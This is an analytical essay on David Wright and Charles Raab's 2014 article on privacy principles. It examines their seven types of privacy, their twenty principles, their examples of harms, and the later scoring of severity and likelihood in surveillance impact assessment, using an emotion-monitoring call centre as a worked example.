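# David Wright and Charles Raab's "Privacy principles, risks and harms" (2014)

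## Why Wright and Raab found data protection principles too narrow

David Wright and Charles Raab's *Privacy principles, risks and harms* (2014) is about how to look for threats to privacy in a new technology or policy before it is used. Wright was managing partner of Trilateral Research, a privacy and technology consultancy, and Raab was a professor of politics at the University of Edinburgh. They argue that the principles behind most privacy law protect personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but do much less for other kinds of privacy, such as bodily privacy. They add nine principles to eleven existing ones and match all twenty to seven types of privacy, so that an assessor has questions to ask about each type.

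The article came out while the European Union was still drafting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the successor to its 1995 data protection directive. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2012, and Wright and Raab hoped to widen one part of it, a duty to assess risky uses of data in advance. They relied on desk research and argument, without surveys or interviews. They left case law aside, though they note that courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on a wider range of privacy types. Their case therefore rests on legal texts and a handful of examples, and depends heavily on the examples.

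### Two assessments, one procedure

Wright and Raab want to improve the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a process for finding and reducing a project's privacy risks, preferably while the design can still change. Organisations have used PIAs since the 1990s. *Conducting privacy impact assessments code of practice* (2014), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the usual steps. The organisation decides whether a project needs a PIA, describes how information will flow through the project, identifies the risks, weighs possible fixes, records its decisions and adds them to the project plan. It consults staff and affected people throughout.

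The Commission's draft regulation used the name data protection impact assessment (DPIA) rather than privacy impact assessment (PIA). Wright and Raab regard the two procedures as virtually identical except in scope. For example, if a city plans to fly camera drones over a park, the assessor in a DPIA asks what footage the city keeps, who can see it and whether it identifies anyone. In a PIA, the assessor also asks whether people can still behave as they like while being watched from overhead, even if the drone never records a recognisable face. Wright and Raab say that most existing PIAs are really DPIAs by this standard.

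### Eleven principles about data

The existing principles go back to the first worries about government computers. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published a committee's report on computerised records. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *New approaches to information privacy* (2016), the committee set out five principles: transparency, limits on use, access and correction, data quality, and security. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, set out eight in its 1980 Guidelines, adding a limit on collection, a duty to specify purposes, and accountability.

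Countries across the world drew on the Guidelines for their own laws. Wright and Raab say that a 1981 convention had more influence in Europe. It came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU adopted the convention's articles in its 1995 directive with small changes of wording, and added rules on when processing is legitimate and on sending data outside the EU.

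In December 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own version of these principles in the standard ISO/IEC 29100. Wright and Raab start from the standard's eleven principles, which fall into four groups by what they require.

| Subject | Existing principles, with their numbers | What an organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| How much data, and what for | Purpose legitimacy and specification (2); collection limitation (3); data minimisation (4); use, retention and disclosure limitation (5) | Have a lawful purpose, gather only what it needs, let few people see it, and keep it no longer than necessary |
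| The person's say | Consent and choice (1); openness, transparency and notice (7); individual participation and access (8) | Offer a choice, explain its practices, and let people see their records |
| The state of the data | Accuracy and quality (6); information security (10) | Keep the data correct and guard it against loss or misuse |
| Who answers for it | Accountability (9); privacy compliance (11) | Put a named person in charge and hold regular audits |

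The data protection principles all presuppose personal data, since without it there is nothing to minimise, correct, secure or show to the person concerned. ISO includes this limit in its definition of privacy principles as shared values that govern the protection of personally identifiable information in information and communication technology systems. Wright and Raab call that definition inadequate and keep only the idea that a principle is a shared value.

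Wright and Raab quote a background paragraph from 1980 in which the OECD acknowledged the same limit, warning that the Guidelines "do not constitute a set of general privacy protection principles". Candid photography, physical maltreatment and defamation fall outside them unless the act has some link to the handling of personal data. Wright and Raab infer that the OECD implicitly recognised both other types of privacy and a need for further principles. It plainly recognised the other types, but it is harder to tell whether it saw a need for more principles, since a drafter might leave out defamation simply because other law already covers it.

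### From the Charter to the assessor's questions

Wright and Raab start from a complaint by Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, who wrote in 2000 that the standard principles protect data about people and not the people themselves. They then turn to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and communications in Article 7 and a separate right to the protection of personal data in Article 8. The two rights are equal on paper, but in practice data protection had a directive, a draft regulation and a regulator in every member state, while privacy, they say, had no directive or regulation of its own. Even the regulators' titles reflected this, since EU states have data protection authorities where other countries have privacy commissioners.

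An assessor who takes every question from data protection law will miss intrusions that involve no personal data and report no problems with the project. Wright and Raab cite the legal scholars González Fuster, De Hert and Gutwirth, who warned in 2011 that when EU institutions check whether security measures respect fundamental rights, they should never check only for compliance with data protection law.

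The claim that the EU had no privacy directive is too broad, though, because Directive 2002/58/EC deals with privacy in electronic communications. The Article 29 Working Party (2011), the group of national regulators that advised the EU under the 1995 directive, described itself as the advisory body on "Data Protection and Privacy" and had some tasks under the 2002 directive as well. The complaint holds better for privacy of the body or of behaviour in public.

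The draft DPIA clause, Article 33, was also somewhat wider than its name suggests. It called for an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", but the assessment also had to cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which on a generous reading include privacy of every kind. Even so, an organisation that processed no personal data would not have needed to do an assessment. *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* (Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2013) reprints the clause in full.

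Wright and Raab would have liked a separate regulation for the other types of privacy. Failing that, they wanted the draft amended to make the full PIA compulsory. They thought a European law on PIAs was unlikely at the time.

### The body scanner and the radio tag

Their clearest example is the airport body scanner. The machines let security staff see the passenger's naked body, as Agence Europe (2008) reported when the European Commission opened a consultation on them. British ministers responded to objections with a promise about data, and the transport secretary, Lord Adonis, confirmed that the images would be deleted immediately, according to *Privacy questions continue as airport scanners move forward* (2010), a bulletin from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

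If the airport keeps no body scanner images, as promised, and nobody attaches a name to them, most of the eleven data protection principles have nothing to apply to. The airport cannot keep an image too long, and it has no record to correct, leak or hand over on request. But a stranger has still seen the passenger undressed. Wright and Raab say that a scanner affects privacy of the person, and that it violates information privacy only if it processes personal information.

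Real scanners were a less clear-cut case. The European Privacy and Data Protection Commissioners' Conference (2010) demanded technical safeguards for travellers' personal data, so the regulators evidently thought the scanners involved some. They also wanted airports to use less intrusive methods, such as hand-held wands, where these would add as much security.

The authorities also considered the body. In February 2009 the Working Party and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint paper on scanners. Its full title, cited in EDPS (2011), lists human rights, privacy, personal dignity, health and data protection. The UK Government's consultation paper, *Code of practice for the acceptable use of advanced imaging technology*, had separate headings for privacy and data protection. According to the European Commission (2011), the European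 Parliament asked for an assessment of scanners' effect on fundamental rights, and the Commission withdrew scanners from its legislative proposal.

The scanner is good evidence that privacy and data protection are distinct rights, but it gives little reason to think that data protection officials overlook the difference. It was also very conspicuous. Wright and Raab's worry applies more strongly to mundane technologies, where a standard form may be the only scrutiny a project gets.

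A radio frequency identification (RFID) tag transmits its identity to a reader by radio, which makes it possible to track the tagged object or the person carrying it. In 2009 the European Commission recommended that industry write a privacy impact assessment framework for RFID. The Article 29 Working Party rejected the first draft and endorsed a revised one in February 2011. As Wright and colleagues describe it, operators start from nine privacy targets, all taken from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, including data quality, legitimate processing, rights to information, access and objection, security, and retention. The framework's fifteen sample risks also concern data protection, such as a missing erasure policy or an insufficient logging mechanism. Wright and colleagues found little attempt to describe a substantive threat to anyone's privacy.

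Wright and colleagues quote Sarah Spiekermann, who wrote an insider's account of the framework and defended the industry group's choice to start from data protection law. She argued that the choice was practical because a company could combine its PIA with its legal compliance check, saving time and money. But she conceded that the law may miss the right to be let alone and people's fear that objects will restrict, criticise or expose them by reacting automatically.

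Wright and Raab conclude that assessors are likely to overlook such issues. Nobody could have tested this prediction in 2013. Wright and colleagues knew of no PIA report that any operator had produced under the framework, so there were no reports to check for omissions.

### Bennett's defence

Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada and Raab's co-author on an earlier book, had already answered a similar complaint. Bennett's *In Defense of Privacy* (2011) responded to surveillance scholars who had come to think privacy too weak an idea for the problems of a surveillance society. He argued that their criticisms often rest on faulty assumptions about how people now frame and govern the issue. As Wright and Raab summarise his defence, information privacy protection had in practice already widened to include social effects and other dimensions of privacy. The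 regulators' papers on body scanners fit that description well.

In *A Response to Bennett's 'In Defence of Privacy'*, Gilliom (2011) still wanted to do away with "the regime of privacy", while keeping privacy itself. Wright and Raab are less critical of the regime. They acknowledge the force of Bennett's defence and propose a more systematic basis for widening the regime's scope. If regulators already consider bodies and behaviour, stated principles should require them, and everyone else, to do so.

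Wright and Raab think that several of the existing principles, such as those on consent, purpose and accountability, could restrain watching and tracking even where no personal data is involved. If so, the problem is less what the eleven principles require than that they apply only to personal data. Wright and Raab also admit that the word "privacy" could lose its meaning if it had to cover too much, but they reply that other types of privacy now have weaker protection and need reinforcing.

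### What the UK regulator did with four types

Wright and Raab had a UK precedent for the wider view. The ICO published Europe's first PIA handbook in 2007, and in the second edition, in 2009, it told assessors to consider four types of privacy: privacy of personal information, of the person, of personal behaviour and of personal communications. The scheme closely resembled that of Clarke, the handbook's principal author. Bennett was also on the research team.

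Wright and Raab later helped to review the handbook. In a study for the ICO in early 2013, Trilateral examined how PIAs could fit into ordinary project and risk management. Wright was on the team, and Raab was an independent consultant. Wright and colleagues found that 68% of the organisations answering their main survey performed PIAs, although only 12 of the 148 answers came from the private sector. In their findings, they "strongly support" the ICO's wide view of privacy and call the draft Article 33 "seriously deficient" for reducing a PIA to a DPIA. They warn that an organisation could comply fully with data protection law and still "intrude dangerously" into someone's privacy.

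Little of this appears in the recommendations. Wright and colleagues made 26, including 15 to the ICO, but did not recommend that it keep the four types. Their second recommendation was a much shorter handbook. The old one was 86 pages long, and every organisation in the case studies wanted a shorter one.

In the consultation draft of its new code, the ICO named no types of privacy, though it still told organisations to go beyond a compliance check. In the final code of February 2014, which drew on the Trilateral study, the ICO named two types, physical and informational, and described the code as "concerned primarily with informational privacy". Organisations may assess whichever aspects they think most relevant. The ICO no longer lists behaviour and communications as types of privacy, and instead treats monitoring them as a way of collecting personal information, which is the framing Wright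 and Raab wanted to escape. Wright and Raab record the cut from the 2009 handbook's four types to two in a note, but in their main text they still offer the handbook as an example for European policy-makers to follow.

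## Deciding which types of privacy and which principles a project affects

An assessor who follows Wright and Raab first decides which of the seven types of privacy a project affects. The assessor then finds the principles for each of those types and turns each principle into a question about the project.

### From Clarke's four types to seven

The types come from a book chapter that Wright co-wrote, Finn, Wright and Friedewald's *Seven types of privacy* (2013). It builds on Roger Clarke's four categories of privacy from 1997: the person, behaviour, communications and personal data. Finn and colleagues concluded that four categories were too few after applying them to six technologies: body scanners, passports and travel cards with RFID tags, drones, whole-genome sequencing, drugs and devices that enhance the brain, and newer biometrics such as recognising people by their walk.

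| Type of privacy | What it protects | Example of an intrusion | Clarke's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The body and its characteristics, such as genetic code | Police take a DNA sample by force | Kept |
| Behaviour and action | Doing as one likes without monitoring, in public or private | A hidden camera records a family's religious practices | Widened from behaviour |
| Communication | Conversations and messages | An agency reads someone's email | Kept |
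| Data and image | Control over records and pictures of oneself | An airport employee posts a passenger's scan online | Widened from data |
| Location and space | Moving about untracked, and solitude at home or in the car | A reader detects the tag in a passport and logs where the holder goes | New |
| Thoughts and feelings | Keeping one's thoughts and emotions to oneself | Sensors in a shop gauge customers' moods | New |
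| Association | Meeting and joining others without monitoring | Facial recognition identifies the people at a protest | New |

The case for the new types of privacy is uneven. Location is well supported, because four of the six technologies can show where someone has been. Thoughts and feelings were at issue in only two, brain enhancement and the newer biometrics, and many uses of those biometrics were still at the research stage.

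Finn and colleagues chose to classify privacy itself rather than the ways of harming it, which Daniel Solove, an American law professor, had listed in 2006. They thought a list of harms was too reactive, and likened it to outlawing murder rather than adopting a right to life.

### Where someone is and what they do there

Wright and Raab distinguish privacy of behaviour, which means that people can act as they wish without anyone monitoring them, from privacy of location, which means only that they can travel without anyone tracking them. A phone company's log showing that a customer spent an hour in a church affects her privacy of location, while a camera inside the church that shows her praying affects her privacy of behaviour. Wright and Raab also count surfing the internet as travel, so privacy of location includes being able to move between websites without anyone following.

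The two types are hard to separate in practice, since an hour in a church suggests what the customer was doing. Finn and colleagues themselves count travel cards as a threat to both, because a record of journeys reveals the passenger's routine. The internet case is more doubtful still, because a list of the websites someone has visited reveals a good deal about their interests but little about their location. According to Koops, Newell and colleagues (2017) in *A Typology of Privacy*, Clarke added a fifth category in 2013, privacy of personal experience, which can also stand in for privacy of thought because companies monitor what people read and view.

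Wright and Raab accept that one technology can affect several types of privacy, so an assessor who is unsure whether a project affects privacy of location or of behaviour can choose both. If the assessor chooses only one, the questions will differ greatly depending on which, because Wright and Raab attach ten of the eleven existing principles to location and none to behaviour.

### Nine more principles

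Wright and Raab add nine principles of their own, continuing the ISO standard's numbering. The last column below, taken from the article's accepted manuscript, lists the types of privacy they match to each principle.

| Added principle | Source given in the notes | Types of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Dignity: no infringement of one's person or reputation | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 1 | All seven |
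| 13. Being let alone | Australian Privacy Charter, "private space" | All seven |
| 14. Anonymity, including anonymous speech | Australian Privacy Charter, "anonymous transactions" | All seven |
| 15. Autonomy: thinking and acting without surveillance | Australian Privacy Charter, "freedom from surveillance" | Behaviour, communication, thoughts, association |
| 16. Individuality and a unique identity | None; directed against profiling | Person, thoughts |
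| 17. Meeting and associating without surveillance | None | Behaviour, association |
| 18. Confidential communications | None | Communication, data, thoughts, association |
| 19. Travelling untracked, physically or online | Australian Privacy Charter, "private space" | Behaviour, location |
| 20. No charge or worse service for exercising privacy rights | Australian Privacy Charter, "no disadvantage" | Communication, data, location, association |

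A civil society group issued the Australian Privacy Charter in 1994. Wright and Raab cite it for five of their nine principles, though they note that its clause on private space does not explicitly mention travel. They probably drew on it for more than those five, since it also has a principle on privacy of communication and upholds freedom of association.

The Australian document had principles on physical privacy, private space and surveillance twenty years before Wright and Raab's paper, so it is hard to accept the claim in their introduction that nobody had formulated principles specifically for the other types of privacy. They mainly add the link to the ISO list and the matching of principles to types.

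### Rights that name no one

The existing principles set out duties for organisations, such as keeping their records accurate, but the added ones mostly set out people's rights without specifying who must uphold them. For example, the duty to uphold a right to travel untracked could fall on the phone's maker, the network, the company behind an app or the police.

Wright and Raab concede that the wording is awkward and that such principles could remain "mere celebratory rhetoric" with no link to policy. But they argue that the threats are everywhere and often hard to trace, so the principles cannot easily address particular people or organisations. As precedents, they cite the preamble to the Australian Privacy Charter, which describes its principles as both the rights of individuals and the obligations of organisations, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which mixes rights with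 freedoms. They add that none of the rights is absolute and that a state may override them under strict limits.

The objection matters less in an assessment than in a statute, because the assessor already knows that the organisation running the project has to act. The assessor can turn the right to travel untracked into a question such as "Could anyone use our product to follow the person carrying it?" This is a better answer to the objection than the precedents, which show only that other people have written principles this way.

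Under the collection principle, an organisation can compare the data it gathers with its stated purpose. It is harder for the assessor to judge how much intrusion is too much under the right to be let alone, because that right provides no similar standard. Wright and Raab interpret it as covering unwanted sales calls, compulsory body scans and being filmed every time one talks to a friend in a bar.

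### Reading the table

The table that connects the two lists has a row for each of the twenty principles and a column for each of the seven types, with an X where a principle applies to a type. All eleven existing principles have an X under data and image, ten have one under location, nine under the person and eight under communication. None has an X under behaviour, thoughts and feelings, or association, and this gap is the article's criticism of data protection. The added principles fill it, with six or seven of them marked under each of those three types.

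Some of the table's marks conflict with the text, however. Wright and Raab write that transparency and notice generally do not apply to privacy of location, because people have a right not to be tracked at all, but the table has an X there. Perhaps the X stands for a possible exception they mention, a city full of CCTV cameras.

The conflict over consent is more serious. Wright and Raab expect rules such as those on consent and purpose to restrain surveillance, including surveillance of people's thoughts and associations, even when it involves no personal data. Yet the rows for consent, purpose, transparency and accountability are blank under both of these types of privacy.

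The column for privacy of the person, by contrast, seems to have too many marks. The body scanner was Wright and Raab's best evidence that data protection principles can fail to cover an intrusion on the body, yet nine of those principles have an X in this column. The marks make sense if they refer to data about bodies, such as stored scans or DNA records. But then the association column should have marks too, because a political party's membership list is data about association and the existing principles fully apply to it.

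Wright and Raab seem to use the X in their table in two ways, sometimes to mark what data protection practice already recognises and sometimes to mark what an assessor ought to consider. They explain the blanks in the consent row by saying that consent is well recognised in data protection but less so for other types of privacy. If so, a blank marks a failing of current practice, but an assessor working through the table would more naturally take it to mean there is nothing to ask.

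Suppose a shop wants to install sensors that gauge customers' moods without recording who they are. The column for thoughts and feelings prompts the assessor to ask about dignity, being let alone, anonymity, autonomy, individuality and confidentiality. It does not prompt the assessor to ask whether the customers agreed or why the shop wants the readings, which customers would probably want to know first.

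The added principles have a similar gap. Principle 20 forbids denying people a service because they exercised a privacy right, as happens when a passenger who refuses a body scan cannot board, but it has no X under privacy of the person. Dignity, being let alone and anonymity have an X in every column, so they cannot help an assessor tell one type of privacy from another. These three principles account for 21 of the 39 marks in the lower part of the table.

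Wright and Raab call the marks indicative and expect people to disagree about some of them. That is a fair defence of individual cells, but it doesn't justify leaving three columns empty. An assessor would do better to ask about consent, purpose and accountability anyway.

### A list or a typology?

Koops and colleagues at Tilburg University think the problem starts with the seven types themselves. They say that Finn, Wright and Friedewald write sometimes about a right, sometimes about something that needs protection and sometimes about the effects of a technology. They find no underlying logic that connects the types, and say the result "feels more like a list than a typology".

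Wright and Raab claim that the seven types of privacy are coherent because all of them concern a person's "space", internal and external, and how the person functions within it and relates to others. This is true, but too general to show how the types differ or whether any are missing.

Koops and colleagues built their alternative from the constitutions of nine countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia. They assumed that the most important kinds of privacy would by now appear in constitutional law. They also studied privacy scholarship from the same countries and looked more quickly at about 27 other constitutions, where they found no major differences. They arranged eight types of privacy by how far each belongs to private or public life, and by whether it emphasizes keeping others out or developing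 oneself.

| Emphasis | Alone | Intimate life | Semi-private life | In public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping others out | Bodily | Spatial | Communicational | Proprietary (using property, such as a bag, to hide things) |
| Developing oneself | Intellectual | Decisional | Associational | Behavioural |

Decisional privacy covers intimate choices, mainly about sex and having children. Wright and Raab had suggested that decisions such as whether to end a pregnancy could come under privacy of thoughts and feelings.

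The larger change is to informational privacy, which Koops and colleagues treat as a layer over all eight types rather than a separate type. Bodily privacy, for example, covers both who may touch someone's body and who may see their medical records. Using this approach would remove much of the confusion in Wright and Raab's table. The eleven existing principles would apply to the information side of every type, and an assessor would ask separately about the physical side, where the added principles matter most.

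Clarke was less enthusiastic about the method. In his notes for a conference panel, *An Instrumentalist's View of Koops et al.'s Typology of Privacy* (2017), he welcomed a scheme that covered more than data and had a firmer empirical base than his own, which he had put together from examples in his consultancy and advocacy work. But he argued that existing law adapts slowly, varies with national culture and results from political compromise. He thought it often falls well short of what people need, so a scheme drawn from it could narrow the policy options that anyone considers. He suggested Australia as a test, since its constitution contains only five explicit individual rights.

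Koops and colleagues can partly answer Clarke's objection, because they also drew on scholarship and went beyond what the law protects. They include behavioural privacy, for instance, while noting that most legal systems do not clearly protect it in public. Still, the objection matters especially for impact assessment, which is partly meant to find threats that no law yet covers. For that purpose, it makes sense to start from new technologies, as Finn, Wright and Friedewald did, even if the resulting list is untidy.

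### How much "privacy" can cover

All of these schemes assume that privacy is several things, and legal scholars still dispute whether that is a sound way to define it. Angel and Calo (2024) argue that privacy scholarship has "no real sense of what constitutes a privacy problem and what does not". They give the example of a renter who lost an apartment because an automated background check pulled in other women's criminal records, and ask whether this is really a privacy problem. They also worry that labelling a harm as a privacy harm could make it easier for a sceptical court to dismiss, and may obscure the value at stake.

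They mainly criticize Solove, who replied in *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026). He borrows an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Solove argues that privacy problems are related in the same way, and that any definition that tries to state their common element will be too narrow or too vague. He considers narrow definitions more harmful, because a problem that falls outside "privacy" seldom gets a law of its own and usually gets no attention.

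As part of his evidence about impact assessments, Solove cites interviews by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that many engineers at technology companies thought privacy meant giving users notice and a choice, or confused it with security. These findings support Wright and Raab's fear that assessors overlook things, and suggest that some do not even consider all the data protection principles.

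Solove is less convincing on the risks of a broad definition. He says he cannot think of a case where a broad definition reduced protection, and that Angel and Calo offer none, but such a case would be hard to spot. He credits the broad approach with bringing rules against manipulative website design into privacy laws, though he admits that separate laws might have appeared anyway.

Wright and Raab's position is somewhere between the two camps. They divide privacy into seven types but, much like Angel and Calo, worry about stretching the word too far. In a note to *Seven types of privacy*, Wright and his co-authors agree with Solove that privacy is not one thing, then say that its common denominator is "the ill-defined notion of privacy itself", which is circular. They then name a more useful core, the integrity and autonomy of the individual.

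The stretching of privacy is easiest to see in principle 16, the right to individuality, which Wright and Raab themselves describe as an anti-discrimination principle. Angel and Calo would presumably ask why it belongs on a privacy list. In court, whether it counts as privacy could decide whether someone has a case. The label matters less in an assessment, where a company that finds its software stereotypes people can fix the problem whatever it is called. The main drawback of a broad list there is the extra time it takes. The table contains 77 marks, each a possible question, and organisations had already found the UK regulator's handbook too long.

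## Identifying and rating the harms

Once an assessor knows which principles a project affects, they work out what could go wrong. Wright and Raab provide a second table for this, with an example of a risk or harm for each of the twenty principles. For the principle of accuracy, the example is a government that holds incorrect data about a woman and puts her on a no-fly list.

Wright and Raab name the kind of risk after every example but one. Their labels resemble the categories in *The Future of Privacy* (1998) by the British social scientist Perri 6 (6 is his surname).

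| Category | What 6 included, as Wright and Raab list it | Principles with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injustice | Significant inaccuracy, unjust inference, function creep (putting data to new uses), presuming people guilty | 10 |
| Risk to personal control | Excessive surveillance, collecting data without consent, denying people the means to protect themselves | 14 |
| Risk to dignity | Lack of transparency, physical intrusion, lack of anonymity, unjustified disclosure | 15 |

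Most principles have more than one label, and six have all three. Eight of the nine added principles have the dignity label and the ninth has no label, so the dignity label barely distinguishes them.

Solove's 2006 list instead classifies sixteen harmful activities into four groups: collecting information (such as surveillance), processing it (such as combining records), spreading it (such as disclosure or blackmail), and invading people's lives (intrusion and interference with decisions). An engineer could use Solove's list to find the part of a system that causes harm, while 6's categories describe the harm to the person affected. Wright and Raab point out that both schemes, like most others, deal mainly with information privacy.

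### From an example to a question

Wright and Raab want organisations to look for risks by asking questions rather than ticking boxes. They leave the assessor to write the questions.

Suppose a call centre plans to install software that infers its 300 employees' emotions from their voices and webcam images and shows supervisors a mood score for each person. EU law has largely banned this use in workplaces since the paper was published. The software clearly affects privacy of thoughts and feelings. It also affects privacy of the person because it measures faces and voices, privacy of behaviour because it monitors people at work, privacy of communication because it listens to their calls, and privacy of data and image because it stores the results.

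Wright and Raab anticipated this kind of product. Their example for the right to autonomy is technology that infers someone's emotional state, or even her thoughts. The table below pairs five of their examples with illustrative questions and harms for the call centre.

| Principle | Wright and Raab's example | Question for the call centre | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (1) | The person has no meaningful choice | Can an employee refuse without losing shifts? | People submit because they need the job |
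| Accuracy (6) | Wrong data puts someone on a no-fly list | How often does the software mistake tiredness for anger, and who checks? | A supervisor disciplines someone for a mood she was not in |
| Autonomy (15) | Technology infers emotions or influences behaviour | Will employees feel they have to act cheerful all day? | Stress and exhaustion |
| Individuality (16) | Profiling stereotypes people | Does the software misread some accents or disabilities more often? | A whole group gets worse appraisals |
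| No penalty for using privacy rights (20) | Targeted advertising makes some consumers pay more | Does someone who turns off the webcam get worse shifts? | Lost income |

The labels are not always a reliable guide to what an assessor should ask. For autonomy, Wright and Raab mention inaccuracy but label the risks only as control and dignity, although Perri 6 treats inaccuracy as a source of injustice. An assessor who relied on that label could miss an employee who loses her job because of a false reading. The assessor would catch her case through the accuracy principle, but only after also selecting privacy of the person or of data.

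### What counts as harm

Many of the examples describe a broken principle without saying what damage follows. The example for consent is that nobody obtained the person's consent, and the one for security is that employees lose personal data. The no-fly list example is more useful because it shows how the mistake harms someone.

Principle 20, on not paying for privacy, is the only one without a risk label. Its example also fits poorly, since advertising can lead to higher prices for people who never tried to exercise a privacy right. Facebook's Beacon and Google's Buzz, which illustrate the principle on travelling untracked, are better examples of disclosure than of tracking. Beacon told users' associates about their likes and preferences, and Buzz was a social network that Google built from people's email without asking them first.

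Wright and Raab also don't rate how likely or severe each harm is. They say the table is indicative and not a comprehensive tool for mapping risks. They had some reason to be wary of ratings. A RAND Europe review of the EU's data protection directive had recommended regulating according to harm, which they call controversial in a field where the moral force of rights has usually come first. But ratings would still help an organisation with twenty problems and a limited budget decide which to fix first.

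An assessor has to decide what counts as a harm before rating it. In 2011 Ryan Calo, an American law professor, distinguished between subjective and objective privacy harms. Subjective harm is the fear or discomfort that comes from feeling one has lost control, and objective harm is an actual adverse consequence. In the call centre, an employee who dreads having the software read her face suffers subjective harm even if no supervisor ever looks at her score. If she loses a bonus because of the score, the harm is objective. Wright and Raab mention the distinction in a note and say that they do not address it. It matters to an assessor because, if dread counts as a harm, the software harms most of the staff from the first day.

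Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove later gave a fuller account of privacy harms in *Privacy Harms* (2022). They were writing about American courts, which often dismiss privacy cases because they see no harm. They distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. These categories would help clarify Wright and Raab's vaguer examples. An assessor who has written "no consent" can go through the list and ask how the lack of consent would affect people's income, health or trust in their supervisor. Citron and Solove also argue that small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

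### Harms to groups and society

In their abstract, Wright and Raab promise to improve the consideration of harms "to the individual, to groups and to society as a whole", but they introduce the table as examples of harms to individuals. A few of these examples, such as intelligence agencies monitoring many people's communications without a warrant, have wider effects, though the table does not list harms to groups or society separately.

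For wider effects, Wright and Raab refer readers to their earlier work, including a 2012 chapter on extending privacy impact assessment to surveillance. The chapter describes four assessments, each including the one before. The first covers an individual's privacy. The second adds the person's relationships, position and freedoms, the third adds effects on groups and categories of people, and the fourth adds effects on society and the political system.

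At the call centre, the narrowest assessment would cover only the mood scores. A wider one would include whether employees still feel free to complain to a colleague, and whether the software treats people with a particular accent worse than others. The widest would include what happens if most employers start to monitor feelings. A single company can do little about that, so a regulator or legislator would be better placed to address it.

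The same interest in wider effects led to the surveillance impact assessment (SIA), which covers privacy, other rights, and the ethical, social, economic and political effects of surveillance. SAPIENT, an EU-funded research project on surveillance technologies, developed a method for it. *A guide to surveillance impact assessment* (2014), which Wright wrote with Kroener and other colleagues but not Raab, sets out the method in twenty steps.

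The guide lists possible consequences for groups, such as finding it harder to recruit members or demonstrate in public, and for society, such as less pluralism and more centralised power. It also has several pages of questions. Some suit the call centre well, such as whether an imbalance of power, at work for example, undermines consent, and whether people will come to believe that those with more power do not trust them. The guide says it will include questions about psychological impacts, but has no section on them.

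### Scoring severity

The 2014 article does not rate harms, but Wright and colleagues do, using a scheme they adapted from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Assessors first list "feared events", meaning anything that could damage something people value, such as their dignity or reputation. Each assessor then gives every event two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | People affected | Damage |
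|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few | None, or minor inconvenience |
| 2 | Some, perhaps specific groups | Significant inconvenience, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| 3 | A large percentage of the population | Serious difficulty, such as losing a job or worsening health |
| 4 | Effectively everyone | Possibly irreversible, such as long-term illness or death |

The assessors add the two scores. A total below 5 means negligible severity, 5 means limited, 6 significant, and anything above 6 maximum.

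It is unclear which population assessors should consider. The description of the top score mentions the whole of society, which suggests a country, but a company might reasonably consider only its own workforce. The choice makes a large difference to the call centre's rating, as these illustrative scores show.

| Feared event | Counting the workforce as the population | Counting the country |
|---|---|---|
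| All 300 employees feel stress from controlling their expressions | 4 + 2 = 6, significant | 1 + 2 = 3, negligible |
| Two employees lose their jobs over false readings | 1 + 3 = 4, negligible | 1 + 3 = 4, negligible |
| One employee develops a lasting psychological illness | 1 + 4 = 5, limited | 1 + 4 = 5, limited |

An event that affects very few people can never score above "limited", even if it kills one of them. The guide allows assessors to leave out the threats behind any event of negligible or limited severity when they consider likelihood. So if the call centre counts the country as its population, it can drop all three events without considering how likely they are.

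In a footnote, Wright and colleagues explain that "negligible" means that few people are affected and is not meant to downplay a serious risk to one person. But allowing the event to be dropped still downplays that risk. It also fits poorly with the 2014 article, in which Wright and Raab ask whether a surveillance system should be presumed safe or dangerous until proven otherwise, and suggest that an impact assessment may require presuming it dangerous. A simple fix would be to keep every event that scores 3 or 4 for damage, however few people it affects.

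Averaging can also produce a total that has no severity level. Under the guide, assessors who cannot agree on a score may use the mean or the median. If the call centre's five assessors average 2.4 for people affected and 3 for damage, the total is 5.4, but the guide has no severity level for totals between 5 and 6. Medians avoid this problem when the number of assessors is odd, because each median is then a whole number.

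The guide's example contains a mistake. It describes five assessors but lists six damage scores (4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 4), including a 5 on a four-point scale. The guide reports a mean of 4.4, which is also impossible on that scale and equals the total of 22 divided by five. The mean of the six scores is 3.67. The mistake does not change the result, because adding the other score of 3 gives more than 6 with either mean. Wright and colleagues left the mistake in the second version of the guide, which came out in October 2014, nearly three months after the first.

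### Likelihood and the risk map

The assessors also rate likelihood by adding two scores, each from 1 to 4. One is for how vulnerable the system is, and the other is for how capable someone is of exploiting that weakness, given their skills, time, money and motivation. The cut-offs are the same as for severity.

The guide's example is a burglar who hacks a CCTV system to find an apartment to rob. The assessors' average scores are 1.8 for vulnerability and 2.6 for the burglar's capability, a total of 4.4, so the likelihood is negligible.

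The scoring works less well when the harm comes from using a system as intended. If the call centre's assessors think only of hackers, they might rate well-protected software 1 for vulnerability and 2 for capability, which makes the likelihood negligible. If they think of supervisors, who can see the mood scores and have a reason to act on them, both ratings could be 4, which makes the likelihood maximum. The guide supports including supervisors, since its list of threat sources includes the police, insurers and companies that run surveillance systems, but its scoring examples all involve someone attacking the system from outside.

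The assessors then place each event on a risk map, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. The guide gives a rule for each corner:

- If both are high, the organisation must avoid the risk or reduce both its severity and its likelihood.
- If only severity is high, it must avoid the risk or reduce one of the two, mainly through prevention.
- If only likelihood is high, it must make the event less likely, with an emphasis on recovering from the damage.
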